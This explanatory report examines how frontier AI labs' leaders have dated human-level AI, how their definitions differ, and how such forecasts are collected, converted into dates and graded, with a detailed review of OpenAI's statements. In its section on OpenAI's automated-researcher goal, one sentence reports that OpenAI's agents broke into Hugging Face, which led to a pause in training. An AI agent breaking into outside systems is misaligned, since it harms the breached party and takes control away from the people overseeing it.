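# AI Labs' Forecasts of Human-Level AI: How the Dates Have Shifted, What Evidence Was Cited, and How They Have Held Up

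## What counts as a lab's forecast of human-level AI

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. Their leaders give dates for AGI in essays, interviews and company documents, and they often revise those dates, sometimes within a year. Officials and investors who plan around the dates first need to know what each statement predicts, which is often unclear.

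Much of the gap between two statements from the autumn of 2026 about when AGI will arrive could come from differing definitions. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI might already be here in the form of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. "I think it might be about this model", he said, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In October Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and now chairs it, put AGI two to three years away in a Wall Street Journal profile that Mint carried. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Brockman, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, called AGI an "almost blurry thing" that people define in their own ways, and expected models of about this generation to cross most people's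 threshold.

### The definitions side by side

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the best-known definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step. The definition also requires systems to outperform people, not merely match them. The word "most" is ambiguous, since it could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. The Charter makes no exception for physical work, so roofing and nursing presumably count.

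OpenAI has not always kept to this wording. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (2026), using the term AGI without defining it. Journalists also vary the wording. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrased the old definition as *all* economically valuable work, done *as well as* or better than humans. The word "all" makes the definition stricter, while "as well as" makes it looser.

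Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". He defined it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, by a list of properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use every interface open to a person working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), with a skill beyond that of the most capable humans.
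- It can take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and complete them by itself, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

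Amodei summarizes his definition as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It requires a much more capable system than the Charter's does. It also requires millions of copies, which depends on the supply of computing power as much as on the model itself. A lab could train a model with all the required abilities and still not meet the definition because it has too few chips.

Hassabis told Big Technology in January 2026 that AGI must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He was rejecting Altman's view that the term is under-defined, and added that AGI should not become a marketing term. On his definition, one missing faculty is enough to disqualify a system. In February, according to Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026), he found that systems still lacked learning after deployment, coherent long-term planning, consistency from one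 task to the next, and the creativity to pose a good scientific question. He has also proposed a test, described in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), in which a system is trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Nearly every human would fail this test, so it fits the term "human-level" only if human capabilities include the best that any human has ever done.

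In 2023, a group of Google DeepMind researchers instead proposed "levels of AGI", which grade a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The levels run from "emerging", roughly the standard of an unskilled person, through "competent", at least that of the median skilled adult, to "superhuman". The scheme also describes degrees of autonomy, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) single out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Anyone using a scheme like this to forecast when AGI will arrive has to specify which level they mean.

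Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, and here too the wording moves. Sarma and colleagues give it once as machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and once as machines that outperform humans at every task. Those are very different events. The looser wording goes back to a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom; the stricter one is closer to what Katja Grace and colleagues ask in their large surveys. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, by its own account, and it does not keep the two apart.)

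A single survey shows how much the wording matters. The researchers Grace's team surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, but they gave "full automation of labor" the same chance only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap in one place to the extra time that economic deployment takes and in another to the framing of the question. The gap is much larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast had moved since the 2022 survey.

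### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical AI system can do most desk work. Given a goal, it handles correspondence, spreadsheets, contracts and code for days without supervision, somewhat better than an average employee. But its developers froze it after training, so it does not learn on the job. After 200 days, it is no better at the work and repeats mistakes that its colleagues have already corrected.

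| Definition | Does it qualify? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | Arguably yes | Learning is not a condition; the doubt is whether desk work amounts to "most" valuable work |
| Anthropic's powerful AI | No | Average-plus office work is far below Nobel level |
| AGI as Hassabis defines it | No | It lacks a cognitive ability that every human has |
| Google DeepMind's levels | On a low rung | It is at least "emerging"; the inability to learn skills counts against "competent" |
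| HLMI, "most human professions" | Unclear | Many professions are physical, and many require learning in post |
| HLMI, every task | No | Physical work alone rules it out |

In the powerful AI row, the system fails because its work is too ordinary. Amodei's list does not explicitly require learning after training, so if the same frozen system worked at Nobel level and ran in millions of fast copies, it might qualify as powerful AI, though Hassabis would still say that AGI had not arrived. The reverse is also conceivable. A system with every human faculty at an ordinary standard would, on a plain reading, meet Hassabis's requirement of "all the cognitive capabilities" but would not be the "country of geniuses" that Amodei describes.

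There is also a dispute about what "cannot learn" means. Present systems can write notes to themselves and read them later. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits in the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) or in a written scratchpad is a detail. He cares whether the system behaves like something that learns from its user, and he thought that scratchpads had gone surprisingly far. Hassabis wants more than a user's data in the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. He told Big Technology that ideally the model itself would change over time, and that nobody had yet worked out the technique. The central question seems to be empirical. Notes store facts well, but it is less clear that they can carry the kind of skill a new employee acquires in six months and could not write down. If they can, the imagined system is no longer a counterexample and the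 two men's definitions become more similar.

Forecasts can also be ambiguous about which stage of AI's progress they refer to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. The delay may be long. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories began to adopt electricity, though software spreads faster, so that figure can't be applied directly to AI. Lab leaders nearly always mean the first stage. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that AI more capable than everyone may be one to two years away, while many of its consequences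 for society take a few years longer.

### Who is speaking, and what kind of statement it is

A company forecast is a date in a document the company issues, while a personal forecast is one an executive gives in an interview, post or essay. The two are easy to confuse because executives are usually identified by their company. Brockman's remark about Astra was personal; as Business Standard noted, OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), leaves out his "might" and does not make clear that the remark was personal. Amodei's essays are also personal. He publishes them on his own website and writes "I think", so "Anthropic predicts" would misreport them unless the company has adopted the same date in a document of its own.

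Company statements can be very loose. OpenAI has written, as "we", that AI doing AI research will become the determining factor in the pace of progress "within the next few years". This statement has a clear speaker and a rough timeframe, but the event it predicts is not AGI, and it would be hard to say when the prediction had come true or failed.

An internal goal is a target rather than a forecast. OpenAI, for example, has set its staff the goal of building an "automated AI researcher", a system that carries out AI research projects by itself. A manager can sensibly set a deadline that she thinks her team has a 30 percent chance of meeting, because a tight deadline concentrates effort. Reading that deadline as her median expectation would wrongly make her look overconfident. A goal can therefore serve as evidence only of what the people who set it think is feasible. OpenAI's goal is also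 narrower than AGI.

The last kind is the conditional extrapolation, which says what will happen if a trend holds. Amodei supplies a clear case: "if the exponential continues", he writes, the wait for AI that surpasses people at practically every task "cannot possibly be more than a few years". He adds in the same sentence that the continuation is not certain. To get an unconditional forecast, one needs the probability of the condition:

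P(arrival) = P(trend holds) × P(arrival | trend holds) + P(trend breaks) × P(arrival | trend breaks)

In an invented example, human-level AI is 95 percent likely to arrive within the period if the trend holds and 10 percent likely if it breaks, and the trend has a 60 percent chance of holding. The overall probability is 0.57 + 0.04, or 61 percent. Arrival is nearly certain if the trend holds, but not much more likely than not overall. Nearly all the reasonable disagreement would be about the trend's chance of holding, which the speaker seldom states.

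### The forms a date can take

A complete forecast would give the whole curve F(t), the probability that human-level AI has arrived by each time t. Lab leaders usually give one point on that curve, or a phrase that constrains it loosely.

A single date, such as "AGI in 2029", is the least informative kind of forecast, though it looks precise. Readers can't tell whether 2029 is the most likely year, the midpoint or a deadline. A range such as "two to three years" gives a span but seldom a probability, so the speaker may be 50 or 90 percent sure that the event will fall inside it. Reports also tend to drop the later end of a range. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* works out Hassabis's range as 2028 or 2029 in the text but gives only 2028 in the title.

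A median is the date m at which F(m) = 0.5, meaning the forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. Survey figures such as 2047 for HLMI are medians for a group, whose members may disagree by decades. A probability by a date gives another point on the curve and is the easiest form to score later. OpenAI's Charter uses this form as a trigger rather than a prediction. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition.

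People misread the "as early as" bound more than any other form of forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and in the same sentence that there were "ways it could take much longer". The first clause means only that the probability of arrival by the end of 2026 is too large to ignore. A forecaster who puts 10 percent on arrival by the end of 2026 and 50 percent by the end of 2031 has a median of 2031, but can honestly say "as early as 2026". So can a forecaster who puts 50 percent on arrival by the end of 2026, so a reader can't infer a median of 2026 from the phrase alone. Lockwood, on a personal site that collects such predictions, writes that Amodei expects superintelligence "as early as 2026", which turns the bound into an expectation and replaces "powerful AI" with "superintelligence".

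The distinction also affects how much a missed date counts against a forecast. Suppose 2026 ends without powerful AI. The first forecaster had given that outcome 90 percent and the second 50 percent, so it favours her view over his by only 1.8 to 1, which is weak evidence. An "as early as" claim therefore carries little risk for the speaker, who has little to retract if the date passes.

Amodei was somewhat more specific in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he gave powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" of arriving within the next few. These phrases describe two points on his probability curve without giving numbers. If "decent" means less than half and "very strong" means well over half, his median was then more than two years away, in 2028 or later, but still within a few years.

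## How the statements are collected and turned into dates

To compare phrases such as "two to three years" or "a decent chance", someone has to find out when the speaker used them and work out the calendar dates they imply. Most of this work is clerical, but it is easy to get wrong. Collectors usually first see a forecast in a news report, where the reporter may have shortened it, dropped a "maybe" or compared it with the wrong earlier remark.

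### From remark to record

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the statement. News stories, newsletters and posts count only as leads at this stage.
2. Trace it to the transcript, recording or document that holds the speaker's own words.
3. Record the speaker and the speaker's role, the day, the exact words, the definition of the event, the form of the forecast (a range, a median, a bound) and any evidence the speaker gave for it.
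4. Convert the words to an arrival date, meaning the calendar date or range of dates that the forecast implies.
5. Link the entry to the same speaker's previous forecast, but only if both use the same definition.

Failing to check a reported forecast against the original interview probably causes the worst errors. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis put AGI "five to ten years away", according to the transcript that Kantrowitz (2026) published in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. A German report on the same interview, heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, says he expects it in five to ten years "at the earliest". That wording removes the upper limit, so even AGI arriving in 2050 would not contradict the forecast. A newsletter, The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, attributes a different range to an interview with the news outlet Semafor.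 Collectors treat that range as a lead and do not record it unless they find those words in the interview.

Hassabis's October 2026 forecast is a useful example because some of its fields are hard to fill. It comes from the Wall Street Journal profile, which Mint reprinted as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind; a personal forecast |
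| Day | Published 21 October 2026; interview day unknown |
| Exact words | "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer"; the range of two to three years is the reporter's paraphrase |
| Definition | A system with the full cognitive range of the human brain |
| Form | A range without a probability |
| Evidence cited | None alongside the date |
| Arrival date | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Status in December 2026 | Open |

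So the range that other outlets repeated is not a quotation from Hassabis. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, nevertheless opens with the range in quotation marks, as if he had said it, and adds that AGI will arrive "completely".

Two outlets also supplied the evidence missing from Hassabis's October forecast. Tom's Guide credited the progress of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Hassabis had cited agents, but in May, in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai outlet, credited work at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis runs, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). A collector who copied either explanation would attach to the October forecast a reason that Hassabis gave five months earlier, or one he may never have given.

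### The conversion

If someone says on day *s* that an event is *a* to *b* years away, the arrival range runs from *s* + *a* to *s* + *b*. For example, "two to three years" on 21 October 2026 gives 21 October 2028 to 21 October 2029, better written as late 2028 to late 2029. The calculation here has to use the publication date in place of the interview date. If the interview took place a month earlier, both ends of the range move a month earlier, which is a small change compared with the rounding in "two to three years".

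Some phrases have to be interpreted before they can be turned into dates. Altman wrote in a September 2024 essay that superintelligence might come in "a few thousand days". That gives a date of about March 2030 if "a few" means two, and about September 2035 if it means four. Because the two readings are five and a half years apart, the entry should keep both dates instead of settling on 3,000 days and the end of 2032. The essay was also about superintelligence, AI well beyond human level, so it does not belong in the same series as Altman's dates for AGI.

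Small differences in wording also change the result. "Within five years" sets *a* to zero, so the range begins on the day of the remark. At a summit in India in February 2026, Hassabis said AGI was on the horizon "maybe in the next five to eight years", according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026). The Indian Express' *Artificial General Intelligence on the horizon within 5 years* quotes him as saying "maybe within the next five years" at the same summit. Taken literally, the first remark gives February 2031 to February 2034, and the second gives any time up to February 2031. The ranges overlap only in that month, although he made both remarks in the same week. The sentences around the two figures differ, so he probably spoke twice and neither reporter misheard him. A collector should keep both entries and not treat the difference as a revision.

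Panda took the quotation to mean that AGI could be a reality by the end of the decade, which is earlier than the range Hassabis gave. The headline kept only the later end of that range, "within 8 yrs", and both the headline and Panda's interpretation left out his "maybe".

When a speaker names a calendar year, no conversion is needed, and converting it can introduce an error. Around the start of June 2026, Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that AGI would come "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", as quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. That means 2029 to 2031, or about three to five years from mid-2026. 澎湃新闻 reported the remark as "three to five years, with an error of no more than one year", which applies the margin twice and would stretch the forecast to two to six years.

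### Which earlier forecast did Hassabis revise?

The profile reported that Hassabis had felt "earlier this year" that AGI was three to five years away. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gave the same earlier estimate without a date. Tom's Guide also repeated it, but added that he had said five to ten years in December 2025 and about 2030 in May 2026. In the QbitAI article, 程 wrote that Hassabis had long said five to ten years and had shortened this to three to five at the beginning of 2026. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, noted that outlets cited different figures, including longer ones from Davos and India, and concluded that the exact trajectory was disputed.

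The reports conflict less than this suggests, because Hassabis made several remarks on different days and the reports picked different ones. Only the QbitAI date is clearly wrong, since the Davos transcript shows him saying five to ten years in late January. The profile's "three to five years" may well come from the Stanford remark, which is the nearest match in 2026. But he had used the exact phrase much earlier, in an interview published in January 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), where he said AGI was "probably three to five years away".

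The choice of predecessor decides how large the October revision looks, and even which way it went. The midpoint of the October range is April 2029. (A midpoint is only a convenient marker here, since Hassabis attached no probabilities to his ranges.)

| Earlier remark | Arrival range | Midpoint | October 2026 midpoint, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, "three to five years" | Early 2028 to early 2030 | January 2029 | 3 months later |
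| January 2026, "five to ten years" | Early 2031 to early 2036 | Mid-2033 | More than 4 years earlier |
| About June 2026, "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | Mid-2030 | Just over 1 year earlier |

Converting a forecast of a number of years into an arrival date requires the date it was made. A reader who learns only that "three to five years" became "two to three" therefore can't tell which of these rows applies.

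The fifth step of the procedure raises a harder problem, because the Davos remark may concern a different event. At Davos, Hassabis required AGI to have physical intelligence as well as every cognitive ability, and he pointed to athletes' control of their bodies and to how far robotics still had to go. The definition in the October profile includes only the cognitive abilities. Marcus presented the Davos and Stanford ranges as two incompatible timelines from one man. The physical requirement could explain part of the difference, but it probably wasn't what made the Davos range long. Hassabis had also said "like 5 to 10 years away" in December 2025, and Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reports no physical requirement with that estimate. The reasonable course is to link the entries and add a note about the definition.

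Definitions also change as outlets repeat them. Kanchwala gives Hassabis's Einstein test a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity as the target, while Exame and the QbitAI article both give a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 work as the target. Hassabis may have used both versions, but only the original recordings could show whether he did.

Misdating is a more ordinary error and is usually harmless. Panda put the "five to eight years" remark on a Tuesday, while an agency report, Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Says AGI 'On The Horizon'* (2026), put it on the Wednesday. A day makes no difference to a range of years, but a month can matter. Hassabis gave his December 2025 forecast on the 4th, though a photo caption in Axios' *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025) places him at the event on 4 November. Google released Gemini 3 on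 18 November, so anyone using the caption's date to study how forecasts respond to new models would wrongly place this one before the release.

Gaps between statements also cause problems, because a forecaster may no longer hold the last view on record. In April 2026 Hassabis told a podcast there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, this assessment had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years. Hassabis supported that reading by saying they were "pretty much on track". But three months earlier, at Davos, he had given a range that started in 2031. A chart of his views should therefore show only points on the dates he spoke, with no line connecting them.

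### Existing collections

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, comes closest to following the same people over time. It charts 15 series of forecasts from about 2023 to April 2026. Each forecaster had to have made at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, under roughly the same definition of AGI. Only two of the series belong to lab leaders, Amodei and Hassabis. The author says that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions and that those who do seldom update them, which would explain why there are so few.

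All the series share one definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. The author concedes that for some forecasters this is "a bit of a stretch". The two lab leaders, Hassabis and Amodei, gave dates for "AGI" and "powerful AI", which both look harder to achieve than automating most cognitive labour. Their dates for the charted event should therefore be earlier than the chart shows, unless the requirement of low cost makes up the difference.

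The chart also shows medians, which lab leaders rarely state, so someone usually had to infer them. It rounds the day of each forecast to one of four dates, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. This matters little when someone revises a forecast once a year, but Hassabis gave different answers in January, February and April 2026, and a few weeks' rounding is a large part of the time between those answers.

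Jessica Taylor (jessicata) publishes a yearly list of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong and evaluates those whose dates have passed. She calls it a "convenience sample" and says she prefers specific, near-term predictions because they are quicker to evaluate. The 2025 edition has dozens of quotations from lab leaders, researchers, journalists and pseudonymous posters, sorted by target year. Her verdicts are only a few words long, and she doesn't set criteria for them beforehand. When she judged Amodei's remark about AI writing 90 percent of code "False in the relevant sense", a commenter asked whether he had simply meant lines of code, the measure she had ruled out.

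The years Taylor assigns to forecasts need careful reading. She files most ranges under their last year, so Amodei's 2025 forecast of "2-3 years" appears under 2028 and Hassabis's "3-5 years" under 2030, which makes both look later than they were. One entry under 2026 reads "true AGI that will automate work is at least 18 months away". This is a lower bound, so the forecaster could have expected AGI in 2040. Taylor also filed a forecast by the research group Forethought under 2035. It was about a century's worth of progress in the decade *after* transformative AI arrives, but she had counted the decade from the date of the prediction. She replaced the entry after a reader asked about it. Another forecaster told her that his deadline had not yet passed and quoted his original post, which gave a probability of about 75 percent. The list omits that probability.

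AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has the most elaborate grading. Each entry has a target date, a written criterion, dated quotations with archived copies and a history of changes. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdicts blind. But the collection is small, with 11 forecasts in the issue of 4 September 2026, five of them settled. The editors say they log "the loudest public predictions", so the selection favours prominent forecasts.

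In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. But the Ledger judges this forecast by whether AI had *displaced* radiologists by about 2021, as measured by falling demand or headcount. Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists, which gives the editors some basis for this reading, but AI could read scans better than radiologists while hospitals went on hiring them. The editors created the entry in June 2026, when they already knew what had happened to employment. The two models agreed that the forecast had missed. Their agreement makes a misread statistic less likely, but it doesn't show that the criterion fits what Hinton said. The Ledger marks his quotation, which it takes from a 2022 university magazine, as "not model-verified".

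The same issue's entry for Hassabis was out of date. It still listed him at five to ten years, although by then he had told Axios that he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and had given his narrower range at Stanford.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviews five groups of forecasters: company leaders, AI researchers, users of the forecasting site Metaculus and two sets of unusually successful forecasters. It doesn't track or grade individual statements. It summarizes the leaders' forecasts as "2–5 years" and notes that their definition of AGI is unclear. Its summary table also lists the leaders as giving a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2026, as of January 2025, but the article doesn't show how a range with no probability became a percentage. The 2026 date is also earlier than the range itself, which starts in 2027 when counted from January 2025. The article's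 Metaculus figures differ because they were recorded at different times. The text, updated in February 2026, gives a 25 percent chance by 2029, while the table keeps the January 2025 figure of 25 percent by 2027.

Two smaller collections of predictions add little about the labs. *AI Prophecy Index* (2025) tracks three researchers, none of whom leads a lab. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous site, accepts "implicit" deadlines, which lets the scorer supply a date the speaker never gave.

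Bold short-term claims are over-represented in most of this material because they attract attention and can be checked sooner. Four of the Ledger's five settled forecasts had a target of 2025, whereas a forecast of "five to ten years" made in January 2026 cannot be proved wrong before 2036. Taylor acknowledges this bias in her own list, since people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive near-term AI.

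Collecting bold forecasts more often than cautious ones can greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose, to invent some figures, that lab leaders make 100 forecasts. Twenty are bold, and 2 of those come true. Eighty are cautious, and 48 of those come true, so the overall success rate is 50 percent. A collector who finds four in five of the bold forecasts and one in ten of the cautious ones will have 16 bold and 8 cautious. On average, 6.4 of those 24 come true, so the collector will report a success rate of about 27 percent, even after grading every forecast correctly.

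Settling the list of predictions before anyone knows the outcomes avoids this problem. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its authors grade all of them in the following edition. From 2018 to 2025 they made 69 predictions, of which 33 came fully true. This 48 percent rate can't be compared with the Ledger's one in five, because the authors choose what to predict and grade the results themselves. But their list includes the misses as well as the hits, and also the dull predictions that nobody would otherwise have collected.

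## OpenAI's forecasts since 2023

OpenAI's leaders have often talked about AGI since 2023 but have seldom given a date for it. In their main statements from May 2023 to September 2026, they gave a deadline for AGI itself only once, when Altman did so in a January 2025 remark. The other statements are about superintelligence or automating OpenAI's own research.

### From AGI to superintelligence

On 22 May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the first forecast in this series, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That implies a date of May 2033 at the latest, but the claim is weak, since a forecaster who gave the event a 5 percent chance could also call it "conceivable".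 They cited no evidence beyond "the picture as we see it now". They were arguing for an international authority with the power to inspect the largest AI projects, and even a small probability of superintelligence would justify one.

Altman made a similar forecast under his own name in September 2024, when he wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", or between about March 2030 and September 2035. He allowed that it might take longer (The Decoder, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*). *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) added the word "just" in its headline. Altman's evidence was that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that companies kept spending more on it (quoted in Lockwood's notes on *The Intelligence Age*).

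He spelled out this argument in a post of February 2025, *Three Observations*. There Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence, *I*, roughly equals the logarithm of the resources, *R*, that go into training and running it. If *R* grows by a constant factor *g* each year, *I* rises by the same amount, *k* log *g*, each year, where *k* is a constant. The wait for any given level of intelligence is then

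years to arrival = (I_target − I_now) / (k log g)

Altman's other observations all support his expectation of steady progress. He expects investment to keep growing exponentially because each step up in intelligence is worth far more than the one before. But he doesn't say where superintelligence lies on the intelligence scale or how far below it present models are. Without that distance, the rate of progress can't be used to calculate whether superintelligence will arrive in three thousand days or ten thousand.

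Altman's one deadline for AGI came in a Bloomberg interview published in early January 2025. "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", he said. Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and "probably" means more likely than not, so Altman's median was no later than that day. The headline of Keegan (2025), *Altman*, changed "probably" to "will", but the article also reported that Altman had admitted to changing the criteria for AGI. In the Bloomberg interview, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". He preferred OpenAI's five-level scale because "you can find people that would call each of those AGI" (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*).

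Altman also admitted that OpenAI's early date for AGI, 2025, had been "totally random", a decade after the company's founding. In NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson objected that he had confessed to one guess and then made another just as speculative. The bad guess in 2015 doesn't discredit the later one, since Altman had seen ten years of research in between. But neither Olson nor TIME, which covered the same interview, reports any reasoning behind the new date.

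That weekend Altman also published *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), an essay in which he wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", in the traditional sense of the term. This claim is about method and gives no date, though readers often take the essay for a forecast. Engineers can know how to build something and still wait years for the money, chips or electricity. The only technical development he mentioned was the arrival of models capable of complex reasoning. He suggested that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025, and announced that OpenAI was turning its aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

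Altman had explained the new emphasis a month earlier. TIME reported his guess that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with "a long continuation" from there to superintelligence. If that is right, the date a system first reaches AGI matters little in practice. But the change also gave OpenAI a more ambitious and more distant goal just as the old one came close enough for people to check whether the company had met it. TIME noted that OpenAI had previously described its mission as building AGI, not superintelligence.

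In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, Altman described OpenAI as above all "a superintelligence research company". He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", but he did not say how close. He gave years only for smaller steps, including systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots that "may" do tasks in the real world in 2027. As evidence, he cited the scientific progress behind two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3, and scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times more productive. The productivity claim is weaker evidence because it is self-reported, not measured.

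In September 2025 Sam Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). Chess programs have for decades done things that people cannot do, so whether the forecast comes true depends on what "extraordinarily capable" means.

### A date for the automated researcher

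OpenAI (2025) made its next, more specific forecasts in a livestream on 28 October 2025, when it disclosed two internal goals. It wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and, by March 2028, what its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", able to deliver larger research projects autonomously. Altman thought both goals "plausible", and noted that the second date was almost exactly five years after the launch of GPT-4. But Pachocki said the dates might be "quite wrong", and Altman added that OpenAI had set goals and "missed them miserably before".

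Pachocki cited as evidence the length of tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a person would need. He put this at about five hours and expected it to grow rapidly, but gave no rate. If it doubled every six months, it would reach about 18 hours by September 2026, or a little over two working days, and about 140 hours by March 2028, or three and a half working weeks. The first figure fits OpenAI's later description of the intern as a system for tasks that take a skilled researcher "a few days". It is less clear whether three and a half weeks is enough for a "larger research project". If the length doubled every four months instead, it would exceed four working months by March 2028. Readers who disagree about the goal are therefore likely to disagree mostly about the doubling time and whether success on well-specified tasks carries over to research.

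OpenAI has not changed the date so far. Heaven (2026) reported in March, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, that the company still planned the full system for 2028. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements and was making "strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

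This time OpenAI published evidence from inside the company. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautioned that its supply of computing power had also grown, and that the tasks hardest to automate would increasingly hold back the rest.

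Spending and running time measure how much OpenAI uses agents, not what the agents achieve. Two other findings are more relevant to the goal. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a "minimal fraction" of what the agents wrote. An automated researcher has to decide what to try next, so OpenAI will miss its March 2028 goal if people still do the planning, however much code the agents write. The low share of planning doesn't prove that agents can't plan, though, because a research plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

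OpenAI could also miss the date by choice. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. It now promised to slow or stop development again if the risk became unacceptable. The speakers in the livestream had not attached this condition to the 2028 goal. Such a pause may have only a modest effect. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power for models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips and made up about 85 percent of the drop.

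### Did the dates move?

| Statement | Event | Wording | Implied date | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, OpenAI | AI above expert level in most domains | "conceivable" | By May 2033 | None specific |
| September 2024, Altman | Superintelligence | "possible" | March 2030 to September 2035, or later | Deep learning improves with scale |
| January 2025, Altman, interview | AGI | "probably" | By 20 January 2029 | None reported |
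| January 2025, Altman, essay | Knowing how to build AGI | "confident" | None | Reasoning models |
| June 2025, Altman | Superintelligence | "close" | None | GPT-4, o3, scientists' reports |
| September 2025, Altman | Models that do what people cannot | "very surprised" otherwise | By 2030 | Expected pace of new models |
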